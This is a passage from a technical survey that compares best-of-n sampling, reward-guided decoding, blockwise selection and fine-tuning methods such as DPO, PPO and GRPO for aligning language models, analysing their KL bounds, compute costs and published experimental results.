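Mudgal and colleagues ran a test on their scorers that suggests why guidance did well on length and poorly on helpfulness. They took 1,500 pairs of responses from the HH training data and 1,500 from the test data, and measured how often each scorer gave the higher score to the response people preferred (guessing would be right 50% of the time).

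| Network | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| Prefix scorer, CD-FUDGE | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| Prefix scorer, CD-Q | 62.4% | 63.1% |

On the test pairs, the reward model is 21 points better than guessing and the prefix scorers are 13 points better, so more than a third of the signal is lost. The pairs were complete responses, for which a perfect prefix scorer would reproduce the reward, so the loss doesn't come from having to predict how a response ends. The scorers presumably do worse on the unfinished text used during guidance.

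Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data. It may also have contributed that the scorers were trained on responses to Reddit conversations but tested on HH dialogues. Both are problems with how the scorers learned, so better training could narrow the gap. Mudgal and colleagues describe good accuracy in this check as necessary but not sufficient for reliable guidance.

Scorer accuracy doesn't explain everything, because blockwise selection did well with the same weak scorers. One likely reason is that 32-token continuations can differ a lot in quality, and the scorer only has to pick out a good one. In token-level decoding, the scorer must at every step rate continuations that differ by a single token, which gives its errors many more chances to affect the text.

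A test of block size on the HH task fits this explanation. As Mudgal and colleagues shortened the blocks, the win rate at a given KL generally got worse. They stopped at 32 tokens because longer blocks would lose the efficiency advantage over best-of-n. But some of the trend may come from how they estimated KL. Their formula adds the best-of-n bound for every block, so for a 96-token response with four candidates per block, the total bound is 1.9 nats with 32-token blocks and 7.6 nats with eight-token blocks. Candidates for a short block are more likely to be identical, which loosens the bound, so short blocks may look worse than they are.

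### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

It may seem odd that best-of-n beats PPO at a given KL, since PPO is designed to balance reward against KL and best-of-n is not. Beirami and colleagues help to explain it by working out exactly how likely best-of-n is to return each response. Imagine arranging all possible responses to a prompt from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, and giving each a stretch as wide as its probability under the base model. Drawing a response then amounts to picking a random point on the line. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. The chance that all n points lie to the left of position t is tⁿ, so best-of-n returns a response whose stretch runs from a to b with probability

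bⁿ − aⁿ

In the paper-acceptance example, with responses ordered from lowest to highest reward, "Hopefully" covers the cumulative probabilities from 0.5 to 0.8, so best-of-4 returns it with probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴, or 35%. The derivation assumes finitely many possible responses, each with a different reward.

A response's position t on this line is also its chance of beating a random response from the base model. The distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL therefore weights the base model's responses in proportion to exp(λt), using position instead of raw reward. Best-of-n weights them in proportion to tⁿ⁻¹. Near the top of the line, tⁿ⁻¹ is almost equal to exp((n − 1)(t − 1)), which is an exponential tilt with λ = n − 1. For all but the smallest n, most of the selected responses come from that region, so the two distributions are nearly the same.

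The table shows how little win rate best-of-n gives up. It lists win rates against the base model, calculated for an ideal case in which each individual response is very unlikely and the reward model is also the judge. The last column is for what Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing responses until one reaches a chosen reward.

| KL (nats) | n | Highest possible win rate | Best-of-n | Rewind-and-repeat |
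|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 2 | 67.6% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| 0.64 | 4 | 80.4% | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| 1.40 | 10 | 91.0% | 90.9% | 87.7% |

Beirami and colleagues show this closeness in worked examples but don't prove it in general. They cite a 2024 analysis by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch that found a small gap in the same ideal case. They also point out that best-of-n is not the most efficient way to use samples. With an average of four draws, rewind-and-repeat would win 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4, but its KL would be more than twice as high.

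*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n with the tilted distribution at the same KL budget, using a simplified model of language. It assumes that the base model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for each token, so only the frequency of each token matters. The paper proves that as responses get longer, both methods settle on the same token frequencies, and the divergence between them, divided by response length, goes to zero.

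Real language models violate both assumptions. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the same question for a Markov chain, in which each token can depend on earlier ones. The proof also requires n to grow exponentially with length. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 samples and a 200-token response about 485 million. Experiments with n below 200 fall far short of these sample counts.

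Yang and colleagues ran numerical tests that are more relevant to practice. They generated random base distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs and compared best-of-n with the tilted distribution for every n up to 1,000. The divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats. With fewer than ten possible outputs, the divergence was larger but still below 0.5 nats.

If best-of-n is this close to the ceiling, no fine-tuned or guided model can be far above it on the same reward at the same true KL, and training errors can easily put such a model below it. This explains PPO's position in the experiments without assuming that anyone trained it badly. If a chart shows another method well above best-of-n, the most likely explanation is that the formula overstates best-of-n's KL.

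### When the reward model is wrong

All of these results measure success by the reward model's score, which is an imperfect substitute for quality. A method that is very good at finding high scores is also very good at finding responses whose scores are too high. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect on true quality and concludes that best-of-n is suboptimal in general.

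They assume that every response has a true reward between 0 and some maximum, taken as 1 here, and that the reward model estimates it with a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from the base model. They ask how far each method's average true reward falls below that of a better target model. The shortfall depends on coverage, C, which is the ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the base model, averaged over the target's responses. C is higher when the target favors responses that are rare under the base model. If the target always gives one of the base model's top 1% of responses, C is 100.

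For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most of the order of

C · log(1/ε)/n + ε√n

The first term falls as n grows because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second term rises because more draws also include more of the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 100 by 0.1 and scores the rest perfectly, so ε = 0.01. Suppose also that the overrated responses get the top scores but are actually 0.1 worse than the others. A single draw then loses 0.001 on average. Best-of-100 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated response and always picks one if it does, so its average loss is 0.063.

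The best n balances the two terms and gives a shortfall of order ε^(2/3) when C is moderate. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case no choice of n does better. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below ε√C/4, a bound that shrinks faster than ε^(2/3) as the reward model improves. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and the effect of C, the best-of-n shortfall is 0.01 and the lower bound for any method is 0.001.

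A method called inference-time pessimism reaches the better rate. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratios and so penalizes large ratios much more heavily. The resulting target weights each response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a cutoff. The method draws n responses to estimate the cutoff, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. A separate constant controls how far the method can move from the base model, so extra samples make the approximation more accurate without optimizing harder against the reward model. For the optimal guarantee, the number of samples must grow as 1/ε, compared with ε^(−2/3) for the best guarantee available to best-of-n. At ε = 0.001, this is roughly 1,000 samples instead of 100.

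This criticism isn't a reason to prefer RLHF or token-level guidance to best-of-n. According to Huang and colleagues, the tilted distribution that PPO and DPO target can also miss the optimal guarantee, whatever the size of its KL penalty. Token-level guidance uses the same exponential weighting.

Huang and colleagues also find that best-of-n reaches the optimal rate with slightly more than M draws if the target makes no response more than M times as likely as the base model does. They consider this condition too strict in general, because the largest ratio between the two probabilities can be enormous even when the average ratio is small.

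Adam Block, who co-wrote that paper, later defended best-of-n with Ved Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (March 2026). They argue that the earlier analysis measured the wrong things. A reward model trained on comparisons has a largely arbitrary numerical scale, which affects squared error but not best-of-n. They therefore measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two responses from the base model, and success by the true win rate against the base model.

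With these definitions the verdict is reversed. Write δ for the rate of disagreement. The shortfall of best-of-n in win rate is at most of the order of

n · δ · log(1/δ) + (the part of the target out of reach)

The last term is the part of the target's probability that exceeds about n/log(1/δ) times the base model's probability, summed over responses. Sriraman and Block prove that when no single response has appreciable probability under the base model, no other method that draws complete responses and scores them can beat best-of-n, with the best choice of n, by more than a logarithmic factor. They also prove that inference-time pessimism can do arbitrarily worse than a simple variant of best-of-n when the goal is win rate.

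The two papers are consistent because average reward and win rate can favor different methods. If the base model's responses always have a true reward of 0.50, a method that always scores 0.51 has a 100% win rate but gains only 0.01 in average reward. A method that scores 1.00 one time in ten and 0.50 otherwise gains 0.05, but its win rate is only 55%, counting ties as half a win. The worst cases for best-of-n in the 2025 paper involve rare responses that have a large effect on average reward but little effect on win rate, because a response counts as at most one win however high its reward.

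The better measure depends on the application. Win rate suits chat, where developers have little besides comparisons to judge responses by. When a rare disaster matters more than many small improvements, average reward is better, because a win rate counts a slightly worse response and a dangerous one as the same loss.

Neither theorem guarantees much for the reward models people use. Sriraman and Block's bound is informative only if it is below 1, since a win rate can't fall short by more than that. Even ignoring the logarithm and constants, the bound for best-of-50 is below 1 only if the reward model misranks fewer than 2% of pairs. Mudgal and colleagues' HH reward model disagreed with human choices on 29% of test pairs. Some of that disagreement comes from inconsistency among the human raters, but probably not enough to bring the true error rate down to 2%. Best-of-n works far better in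 practice than this worst-case bound guarantees, presumably because real reward models make many of their mistakes on pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality.

The guarantee also weakens when the opponent is not the base model, as on public leaderboards, which often compare models with a strong system such as GPT-4. The error term then grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio, over all responses, of the opponent's probability to the base model's. L could be very large for long responses from a very different model.

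According to both papers, best-of-n eventually suffers from reward hacking as n increases, so its optimality depends on choosing n well. Huang and colleagues doubt that developers can do this in practice, because the right n may differ from prompt to prompt. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block offer the simple variant, which draws many responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M, where M is fixed in advance. Drawing more responses locates the top 1/M more precisely but doesn't make the selection stricter. Sriraman and Block still expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the dominant choice wherever developers can tune n.

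The papers also give different accounts of the same experiments. Huang and colleagues report that pessimism avoided the decline at large n and in several cases reached a higher peak than best-of-n. Sriraman and Block say that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better in those experiments, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed.

Sriraman and Block also prove that matching a target distribution that makes some responses M times as likely as the base model does can require about M samples, even with a perfect reward model. This limit applies only to methods that draw complete responses from the base model and score them. Blockwise selection avoids it by discarding weak continuations early, which is how six candidates at a time could match best-of-50. Fine-tuning avoids it more fully, since a trained model can be 1,000 times as likely to produce a response and still need only one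 sample per prompt.

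## The case that fine-tuning is worth its training cost

Fine-tuning needs extra compute only during training. The tuned model then generates text with the same compute as the base model, with no second network to run. Training can also make responses common that the base model almost never produces.

### When training pays for itself

Whether a training run is worthwhile depends on how many responses the model will write before someone replaces it. The break-even point is

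number of responses = training cost / extra cost per response

where the extra cost is whatever guidance or selection spends on a response beyond ordinary generation.

Training a 7-billion-parameter base model with DPO on 160,000 preference pairs, about the size of the HH dataset, takes about 5.4 × 10^18 operations if each sequence is 300 tokens long. With two sequences per pair, the data contains 96 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, processing a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. DPO takes eight because it trains one copy of the model and runs the same tokens through a frozen copy. By the same rule, generating a 200-token response takes 2.8 × 10^12 operations, ignoring the prompt.

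| Method applied to the frozen 7B model | Extra cost, as a multiple of ordinary generation | Break-even (responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance by scorers with 3.3 billion parameters in total, run once per token | 0.47 | 4.1 million |
| Guidance by a 7B scorer that rates 20 candidate tokens per step | 20 | 96,000 |
| Best-of-16 with a 7B reward model | 31 | 62,000 |

These figures are calculated from the stated assumptions, not measured, and operation counts are only a rough guide to time and money. A service that generates a million responses a day would pass the highest figure in just over four days, while a research group with 10,000 test prompts would never reach the lowest.

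The table leaves out the cost of training the scorers and the reward model. Including it would lower the break-even points. If training the scorers costs more than fine-tuning, as it did by a small margin for Carleton and colleagues, fine-tuning is the better choice from the first response for a developer who wants one fixed balance of rewards.

The break-even points rise if training takes more than one successful DPO run. A search over 20 settings, like the one Han and colleagues ran for PPO, would raise the first figure in the table to 82 million responses. The developer also has to retrain whenever the preferences change, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out, so only the responses the model generates between updates count toward breaking even.

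### PPO, DPO and their ingredients

Using little compute to generate text is only an advantage if the fine-tuned model is good. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model already trained on example responses. They varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts, and scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks that ranged from factual knowledge and coding to safety and instruction following.

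The data mattered most. The base model averaged 56.8 points, and after DPO the average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on the dataset. The worst dataset came from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots. Training on their 2024 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best was UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with separate ratings for different aspects of each response.

The choice of algorithm made less difference. Across five datasets, PPO averaged 0.7 points more than DPO when both used the same labeled data. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. DPO takes less compute to train, partly because the model writes no responses during training. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this may also hold DPO back, since it never learns from the model's current responses.

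Their experiment with reward models weakens the case for PPO. When they replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data, the gain from best-of-16 over the base model rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points on benchmarks that call for long answers. PPO's average over all 11 benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of grade-school math. The two averages cover different benchmarks, but best-of-n evidently benefited much more from the better reward model.

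PPO benefited from well-chosen prompts, which don't need labels. Training on prompts from the math benchmark's training set, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raised accuracy from 46% to 62%.

### What online training added

Standard DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. These pairs become less representative of what the model would write as training changes it. Online training avoids this by using a reward model or an automatic checker to score new responses from the current model.

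In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline and online training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For chat, their DPO runs paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. The offline run generated all responses with the starting model, the online run used the latest model at every step, and semi-online runs updated the generating model every few steps. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

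The table shows chat quality as the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The last column gives accuracy on Math500 for separate models trained on math problems with an automatic checker.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 32.0% | 47.4% |
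| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 58.1% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 23 to 30 points on chat and by five on math. Semi-online DPO came within two points of online DPO in every column, and it is easier to run efficiently because the responses for several steps can be generated in parallel. Neither GRPO nor DPO trains a value function, so they avoid the difficulty that Han and colleagues blame for PPO's weakness. However, Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO runs often diverged suddenly, although changing one optimizer setting made this less common.

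Some of the chat gain may come from exploiting the reward model, which favors long answers. Responses grew longer during online training, and the researchers tried to limit this by choosing model versions by length-normalized reward. Online DPO on chat alone also cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math together avoided this loss, and the model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval with the GPT-4o judge. Developers can therefore protect an ability by including it in training, but they have to know in advance which abilities need protection.

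Other work also suggests that training on fresh responses helps. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites eight papers from 2024 in which training on the current model's own responses significantly outperformed offline training. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which offline DPO and reward-model-based RLHF perform equally well and online DPO outperforms both. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026) still used DPO with three rounds of fresh responses as a strong baseline for offline methods. A guided model that only matches offline DPO may therefore be well behind the best fine-tuned model.

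### Responses the base model almost never writes

Fine-tuning can in principle produce answers that the base model never samples, whereas best-of-n can only choose among the base model's samples. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a small programming language based on a 2010 puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. In one family of problems, the program must recognize tapes that contain a particular sequence of colors. Their base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

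GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward also failed. Every response in a group scored zero, so none was better than the average and there was nothing to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The score rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no program passing every test, but the model had changed enough to occasionally produce complete solutions. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family.

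A run of 12,800 failures suggests that the base model's average success rate was below about 0.02%. At that rate, best-of-n would need at least 3,000 samples for an even chance of solving a typical problem. Guidance would have trouble too, because if a value function were trained on the base model's responses with the all-or-nothing reward, every training reward would be zero. Partial credit might provide a useful training signal.

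Researchers disagree about how often training goes beyond the base model in this way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers elicits no reasoning that the base model lacks. Some of the evidence is that base models match or overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. Sun and colleagues accept that training mostly sharpens existing skills on easier problems or with weaker training setups, but they show that it can do more when the reward gives credit for partial progress. A chat reward model gives every response a graded score, so the all-zero problem rarely arises in chat, but it's unclear how often a better chat answer has to be one that the base model would hardly ever write.

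### Distilling best-of-n into the weights

A developer who likes the output of best-of-n can train a model to imitate it. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) does this with a loss derived from the exact form of the best-of-n distribution. For each prompt, the method draws eight responses from the base model, ranks them with a reward model, and keeps the best and the worst.

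One part of the loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best responses. This would be enough with unlimited data, because the best-of-8 distribution minimizes that part of the loss, but this fine-tuning barely improved on the base model with the data available.

The other part also uses the worst responses. Because best-of-n weights a response in proportion to tⁿ⁻¹, where t is its position on the line from worst (0) to best (1), it raises the log-ratio of the best response's probability to the worst one's by (n − 1) · (log t_best − log t_worst) compared with the base model. Averaged over draws, this comes to

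(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

or 18.15 when n = 8. Training penalizes the squared difference between this target and the increase that the model has actually achieved. The target depends only on n, so the developer doesn't have to tune a KL penalty.

Training on this second part alone can reach the target by making both responses less likely, as long as the probability of the worst one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Supervised fine-tuning prevents this drop by keeping the best responses likely. BoNBoN combines the two parts with weights of 0.005 and 0.995, which makes their contributions to the loss about equal.

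The experiments used Pythia 2.8B on HH dialogue and Reddit summaries. On HH, BoNBoN won about 85% of comparisons with the base model, close to the ideal of 89% (8/9) for best-of-8. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but their responses were then nearly twice as long on average. BoNBoN changed the length little and had a better tradeoff between win rate and estimated KL. Each training run took about three hours on three A100 GPUs, not counting the time to draw the samples.

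The same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the results, so the win rate measures how well BoNBoN imitates best-of-n, not whether people would prefer its answers. The DPO and IPO baselines were offline, like BoNBoN. Gui and colleagues suggest that the reported advantage of online methods may be artificial, because their offline procedure already comes close to an optimal target. Later results from Lanchantin and colleagues count against this, because online DPO beat offline DPO by a wide margin even though the offline version also learned from the best and worst of the starting model's own responses. Neither study compared BoNBoN with an online method.

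Distillation can also be repeated. Best-of-4 from a model that perfectly imitates best-of-4 is the same as best-of-16 from the original base model, and five such rounds would give best-of-1,024. Training would need 20 draws per prompt instead of 1,024, and the final model would need only one. In practice, each round loses some accuracy, and training amplifies any error in the reward model as much as real quality. BOND works on this principle. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes it as a method that fine-tunes a model toward best-of-n and can update the model it samples from as training proceeds. *TreeBoN* (2024) lists another variant, variational best-of-n, which trains the model by minimizing its KL divergence to the best-of-n distribution.

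### Combining fine-tuning with selection

A developer can fine-tune a model and then apply guidance or selection to it. Mudgal and colleagues tried this on the HH task by applying blockwise selection to a model they had already trained with DPO. They reused the existing prefix scorer, which had not been trained on the DPO model's outputs.

Combining DPO with blockwise selection gave the best overall tradeoff between win rate and KL, though its lead was narrow at larger KL values. Its main benefit was efficiency. With eight candidates per block, it had about the same win rate and KL (about 5 nats) as blockwise selection with 32 candidates on the base model, so DPO replaced three-quarters of the sampling. DPO and selection each accounted for 2.5 nats of the combination's KL. In the 7B example above, saving 24 candidates per response would offset the compute used for the DPO run after 80,000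 responses.

Adding the two KL values gives only a rough total. Selection favors the same high-reward responses that DPO has already made more likely, so the true KL can exceed the sum. For instance, best-of-32 from a perfectly distilled best-of-32 model is equivalent to best-of-1,024. Its KL is 5.9 nats, while adding the two stages gives 5.0. But the figures for blockwise selection are upper bounds, so the match in KL is less certain than the saving in samples.

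Mudgal and colleagues also compared blockwise selection with best-of-n on the DPO model, using four candidates for each, and the two performed equally well. A developer with a good fine-tuned model could therefore skip the prefix scorer and rerank four complete responses, at least if users don't mind waiting for all four to finish.

Methods that included fine-tuning didn't always do better. With response length as the reward, blockwise selection on the base model beat DPO plus best-of-n when both used 4, 8 or 16 candidates, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. The prefix scorer was accurate in that test, and steering during generation helped more than starting from a better model. On helpfulness, where the scorer was much less accurate, steering had no advantage over reranking.

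Given these results, the three methods are better treated as partly complementary. Developers can divide compute between training and sampling, and the best split depends on how many responses the model will write and how often its goals will change. Training can put preferences that every user shares into the weights, which adds no computation per response, while decoding is better suited to preferences that differ between users or change often. A developer who already has a fine-tuned model mainly needs to know how much guidance or selection would add to it, which a comparison between guidance on an untuned base model and DPO alone doesn't measure.

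## Does guidance still win when compute per query is equal?

Most experiments compare one setting of guidance with a single draw from a fine-tuned model or with best-of-n at a round value of n, and these baselines rarely use the same amount of compute as guidance. Blockwise selection has beaten best-of-n when both generated the same number of tokens. The main studies of token-level guidance did not include an equal-compute test, but a simple estimate of the compute used shows which value of n would have made the comparison fair.

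### Cost per token

Let m be the number of operations the base model uses per token, s the number the prefix scorer uses, and r the number the best-of-n reward model uses. Guidance scores k candidate tokens at each step.

| Method | Operations per token of the final response |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | m |
| Guidance, one scorer pass per candidate | m + k·s |
| Guidance, one scorer pass for all candidates | m + s |
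| Best-of-n | n·(m + r) |
| Blockwise selection among n continuations | n·(m + s) |

Guidance with k candidates therefore costs the same as best-of-n when

n = (m + k·s) / (m + r)

If the scorer is tiny, best-of-n can draw barely more than one sample with the same compute, so guidance only has to beat an ordinary response. If the scorer is as large as the base model and scores 20 candidate tokens at each step (k = 20), n is between 10.5 and 21, depending on the size of the reward model.

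These formulas hold only if the software caches prefixes, meaning it stores each network's intermediate results for the text so far and computes only the new token. Without a cache, the scorer rereads the prompt and the unfinished response for every candidate. For a 100-token prompt and a 100-token response, that is about 150 tokens per candidate on average, so k·s becomes 150·k·s. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because its reward model reads each response once, after it is complete.

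### Converting the published comparisons

Han and colleagues compared Value Augmented Sampling with best-of-128. Their value function was as large as the 7-billion-parameter base model and scored 20 candidates per step, so guidance needed the compute of 21 base-model passes per token. The reward models were much smaller, with 780 million parameters for summarization and about 300 million for dialogue, so best-of-19 or best-of-20 would have used the same compute as guidance. Best-of-128 used between six and seven times as much, which agrees with their claim of at least a sixfold saving. The saving depends on caching, because without it the value function would reread the text for every candidate and guidance would need about 3,000 passes per token, more than 20 times the compute of best-of-128.

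Rashid and colleagues compared a guided decoder called PARGS with best-of-10. PARGS scores 10 candidates per step, using a reward model trained on both unfinished and complete responses. The table converts both sets of experiments with the formula above, assuming that every scorer caches its prefixes.

| Experiment | Scorer size | Guidance cost, in base passes | Equal-cost n | n actually used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
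| Value Augmented Sampling, 7B base, summaries | 7B | 21 | 19 | 128 |
| Value Augmented Sampling, 7B base, dialogue | 7B | 21 | 20 | 128 |
| Value Augmented Sampling, 7B base, dialogue | 1B | 3.9 | 3.7 | none |
| PARGS, 7B base, dialogue | 0.3B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 10 |
| PARGS, 7B base, general instructions | 1.3B | 2.9 | 2.4 | 10 |
| PARGS, 0.7B base, summaries | 0.3B | 5.3 | 3.7 | 10 |

Guidance roughly tied with best-of-n in Han and colleagues' comparison, even though the comparison favored best-of-n. If the reward model judged the responses, best-of-128 would beat best-of-20 about 86% of the time. The difference would probably be smaller with GPT-4, the judge they used, and there might be none if selection from 128 responses had already begun to exploit the reward model's errors. Guidance would still probably have a clear lead over best-of-20.

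They compared guidance with only one other method at equal compute, PPO with tree search, which explores several continuations of the PPO model's text before choosing one. Guidance won. They also tried a 1-billion-parameter value function, which reduces the compute needed for guidance by about four-fifths. It beat the base model 68% of the time, less often than the larger value function did. They didn't test best-of-4, which would have been the natural comparison.

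For PARGS, the table suggests that best-of-10 used about three to seven times as much compute as guidance. That would make best-of-10's win on dialogue less impressive and its narrow loss on summaries more damaging. However, Rashid and colleagues' compute estimate counts only one new token per scorer call, and their scorer for these two tasks was DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions. Adding a token changes DeBERTa's representation of all the earlier ones, so the software can't reuse the old results. With a 100-token prompt and a 100-token response, PARGS on the 7-billion-parameter model would use the compute of about 71 base passes per token, while best-of-10 would use about 11. An equal-compute comparison would then require best-of-65, and the published comparison would favor guidance by giving it more compute.

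The general-instruction test avoids this problem because its scorer, Phi-1.5, processes text from left to right and can cache prefixes. Best-of-10 clearly beat guidance on that test, but it used about four times as much compute. Comparing guidance with best-of-2 or best-of-3 would show whether best-of-10 won because of its extra samples.

Comparisons with fine-tuned models can favor guidance because it uses more compute per query. In Han and colleagues' dialogue test, the DPO model used one pass per token and the guided model used 21. With the same compute, the DPO model could have generated 20 responses and returned the best. The guided model's win over a single DPO response is therefore weak evidence that it would beat the best of 20.

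### Tests that fixed the budget

Mudgal and colleagues came closer to such a test with response length as the reward. Blockwise selection on the untuned base model beat DPO plus best-of-n when both used the same number of candidates. This equalized generated tokens but not total operations. The prefix scorer was a further-trained copy of the base model, so each candidate token required two passes. Best-of-n required only one, because software can count a response's length with almost no computation. A stricter test would compare blockwise selection among 8 continuations with DPO plus best-of-16. Similarly, when selection among 6 continuations matched best-of-50, it used about an eighth of the generated tokens but about a quarter of the operations.

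In a broader test, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, October 2025) compared blockwise selection with best-of-30 on eight models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. For every task except math, responses had up to 128 tokens, divided into four blocks of 32. Drawing 30 candidates for each block requires 3,840 tokens, the same as best-of-30. For math, the blocks and the token budget were both twice as large.

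Quamar and colleagues' main idea was to spend this budget unevenly across blocks. A decaying schedule might draw 64 candidates from the base model for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8. A growing schedule reverses the order. They argue that the opening matters most because it sets the direction of the response. On 50 prompts, the variance of the candidates' rewards fell by nearly half from the first block to the second and by more than three-quarters by the fourth, so there was less to gain from extra draws near the end.

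GPT-4.1 compared each method's responses with ordinary responses from the same model on 300 prompts per task. The table shows win rates averaged over the eight models, calculated from the paper's results. The decaying and growing columns also average over three versions of each schedule.

| Task | Best-of-30 | Growing | Uniform | Decaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, HH | 70.5% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
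| Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Positive film reviews | 80.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Grade-school math | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

The decaying schedule beat best-of-30 in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia 6.9B on math, where both methods usually lost to the model's ordinary responses.

Most of the gain came from selecting in blocks. Uniform blockwise selection beat best-of-30 by 4 to 8 points, and the decaying schedule added less than 2 more. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the decaying schedule's advantage over uniform selection is hard to establish for any one model. It leads the growing schedule by more, 4 to 7 points, which supports the view that early choices matter more than late ones.

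Matching token counts again leaves out the scorer's compute. Blockwise selection scores 120 candidates, while best-of-30 scores 30, and without caching, each scoring call processes all the text so far again. With a 100-token prompt, the decaying schedule would need about 12% more operations than best-of-30 on the harmlessness tasks, where the scorer was small, and about 80% more on math, where the scorer had 7 billion parameters. The harmlessness result would probably hold if this compute were counted. The math result would need to be compared with about best-of-54 instead, unless the software cached the scorer's prefixes.

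These results seem to conflict with those of Mudgal and colleagues, who found that best-of-n beat blockwise selection on helpfulness. But that comparison held KL divergence from the base model equal, while Quamar and colleagues held the number of tokens equal. Choosing once among 30 candidates gives a KL divergence of at most 2.4 nats, and choosing four times gives up to 9.7. Blockwise selection can therefore move much further from the base model for the same compute. Whether this is an advantage depends on how much drift the developer will accept.

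Quamar and colleagues also compared several of these systems with Llama 405B on the harmlessness of their replies to HH prompts. A Llama 3.1 8B model with only supervised fine-tuning won 84.3% of the time using blockwise selection with the decaying schedule. The DPO version won 67.0% of the time with best-of-30 and 84.8% with the decaying schedule. Blockwise selection without preference training thus beat DPO plus best-of-n at the same token budget, as it had in Mudgal and colleagues' length test. Adding DPO to blockwise selection raised the win rate by only 0.5 percentage points.

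The best-of-30 results in this comparison look suspicious. Best-of-30 responses beat the supervised model's ordinary responses 69% of the time, yet they won only 57% of the time against Llama 405B, while the ordinary responses won 65%. Win rates against different opponents don't have to agree exactly, but a reversal this large suggests a problem with the baseline or the judge.

In a separate test, the decaying schedule beat DPO, with win rates of 78.7% against 72.3% for one model and 81.3% against 80.0% for another. The DPO models generated only one response per prompt and were trained on only a quarter of the dataset, so the test was far from equal in compute.

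### Cheaper guidance

The most direct way to reduce the compute that guidance uses is to replace the k scorer passes with one. GenARM does this. Han and colleagues tried to, but their version failed because it handled rare tokens badly. Considering at most the 2,000 most likely tokens helped a lot. Splitting the scorer's output into a value for the text so far and an adjustment for each token also helped, because the scorer could then rely on the text's value when a token was rare. Neither change matched the slower k-pass method.

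Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, had more success by changing the training target. Their method, FaRMA, values a prefix by its best possible ending instead of its average one. Training alternates between two losses. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses, and the second is

½ · [V(prefix) − max over next tokens z of V(prefix + z)]²

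The second loss passes the reward of a good ending back through the response, one token at a time. Finding the maximum value across possible next tokens would normally take one scorer pass per vocabulary token, but FaRMA's scorer produces all the values in one pass.

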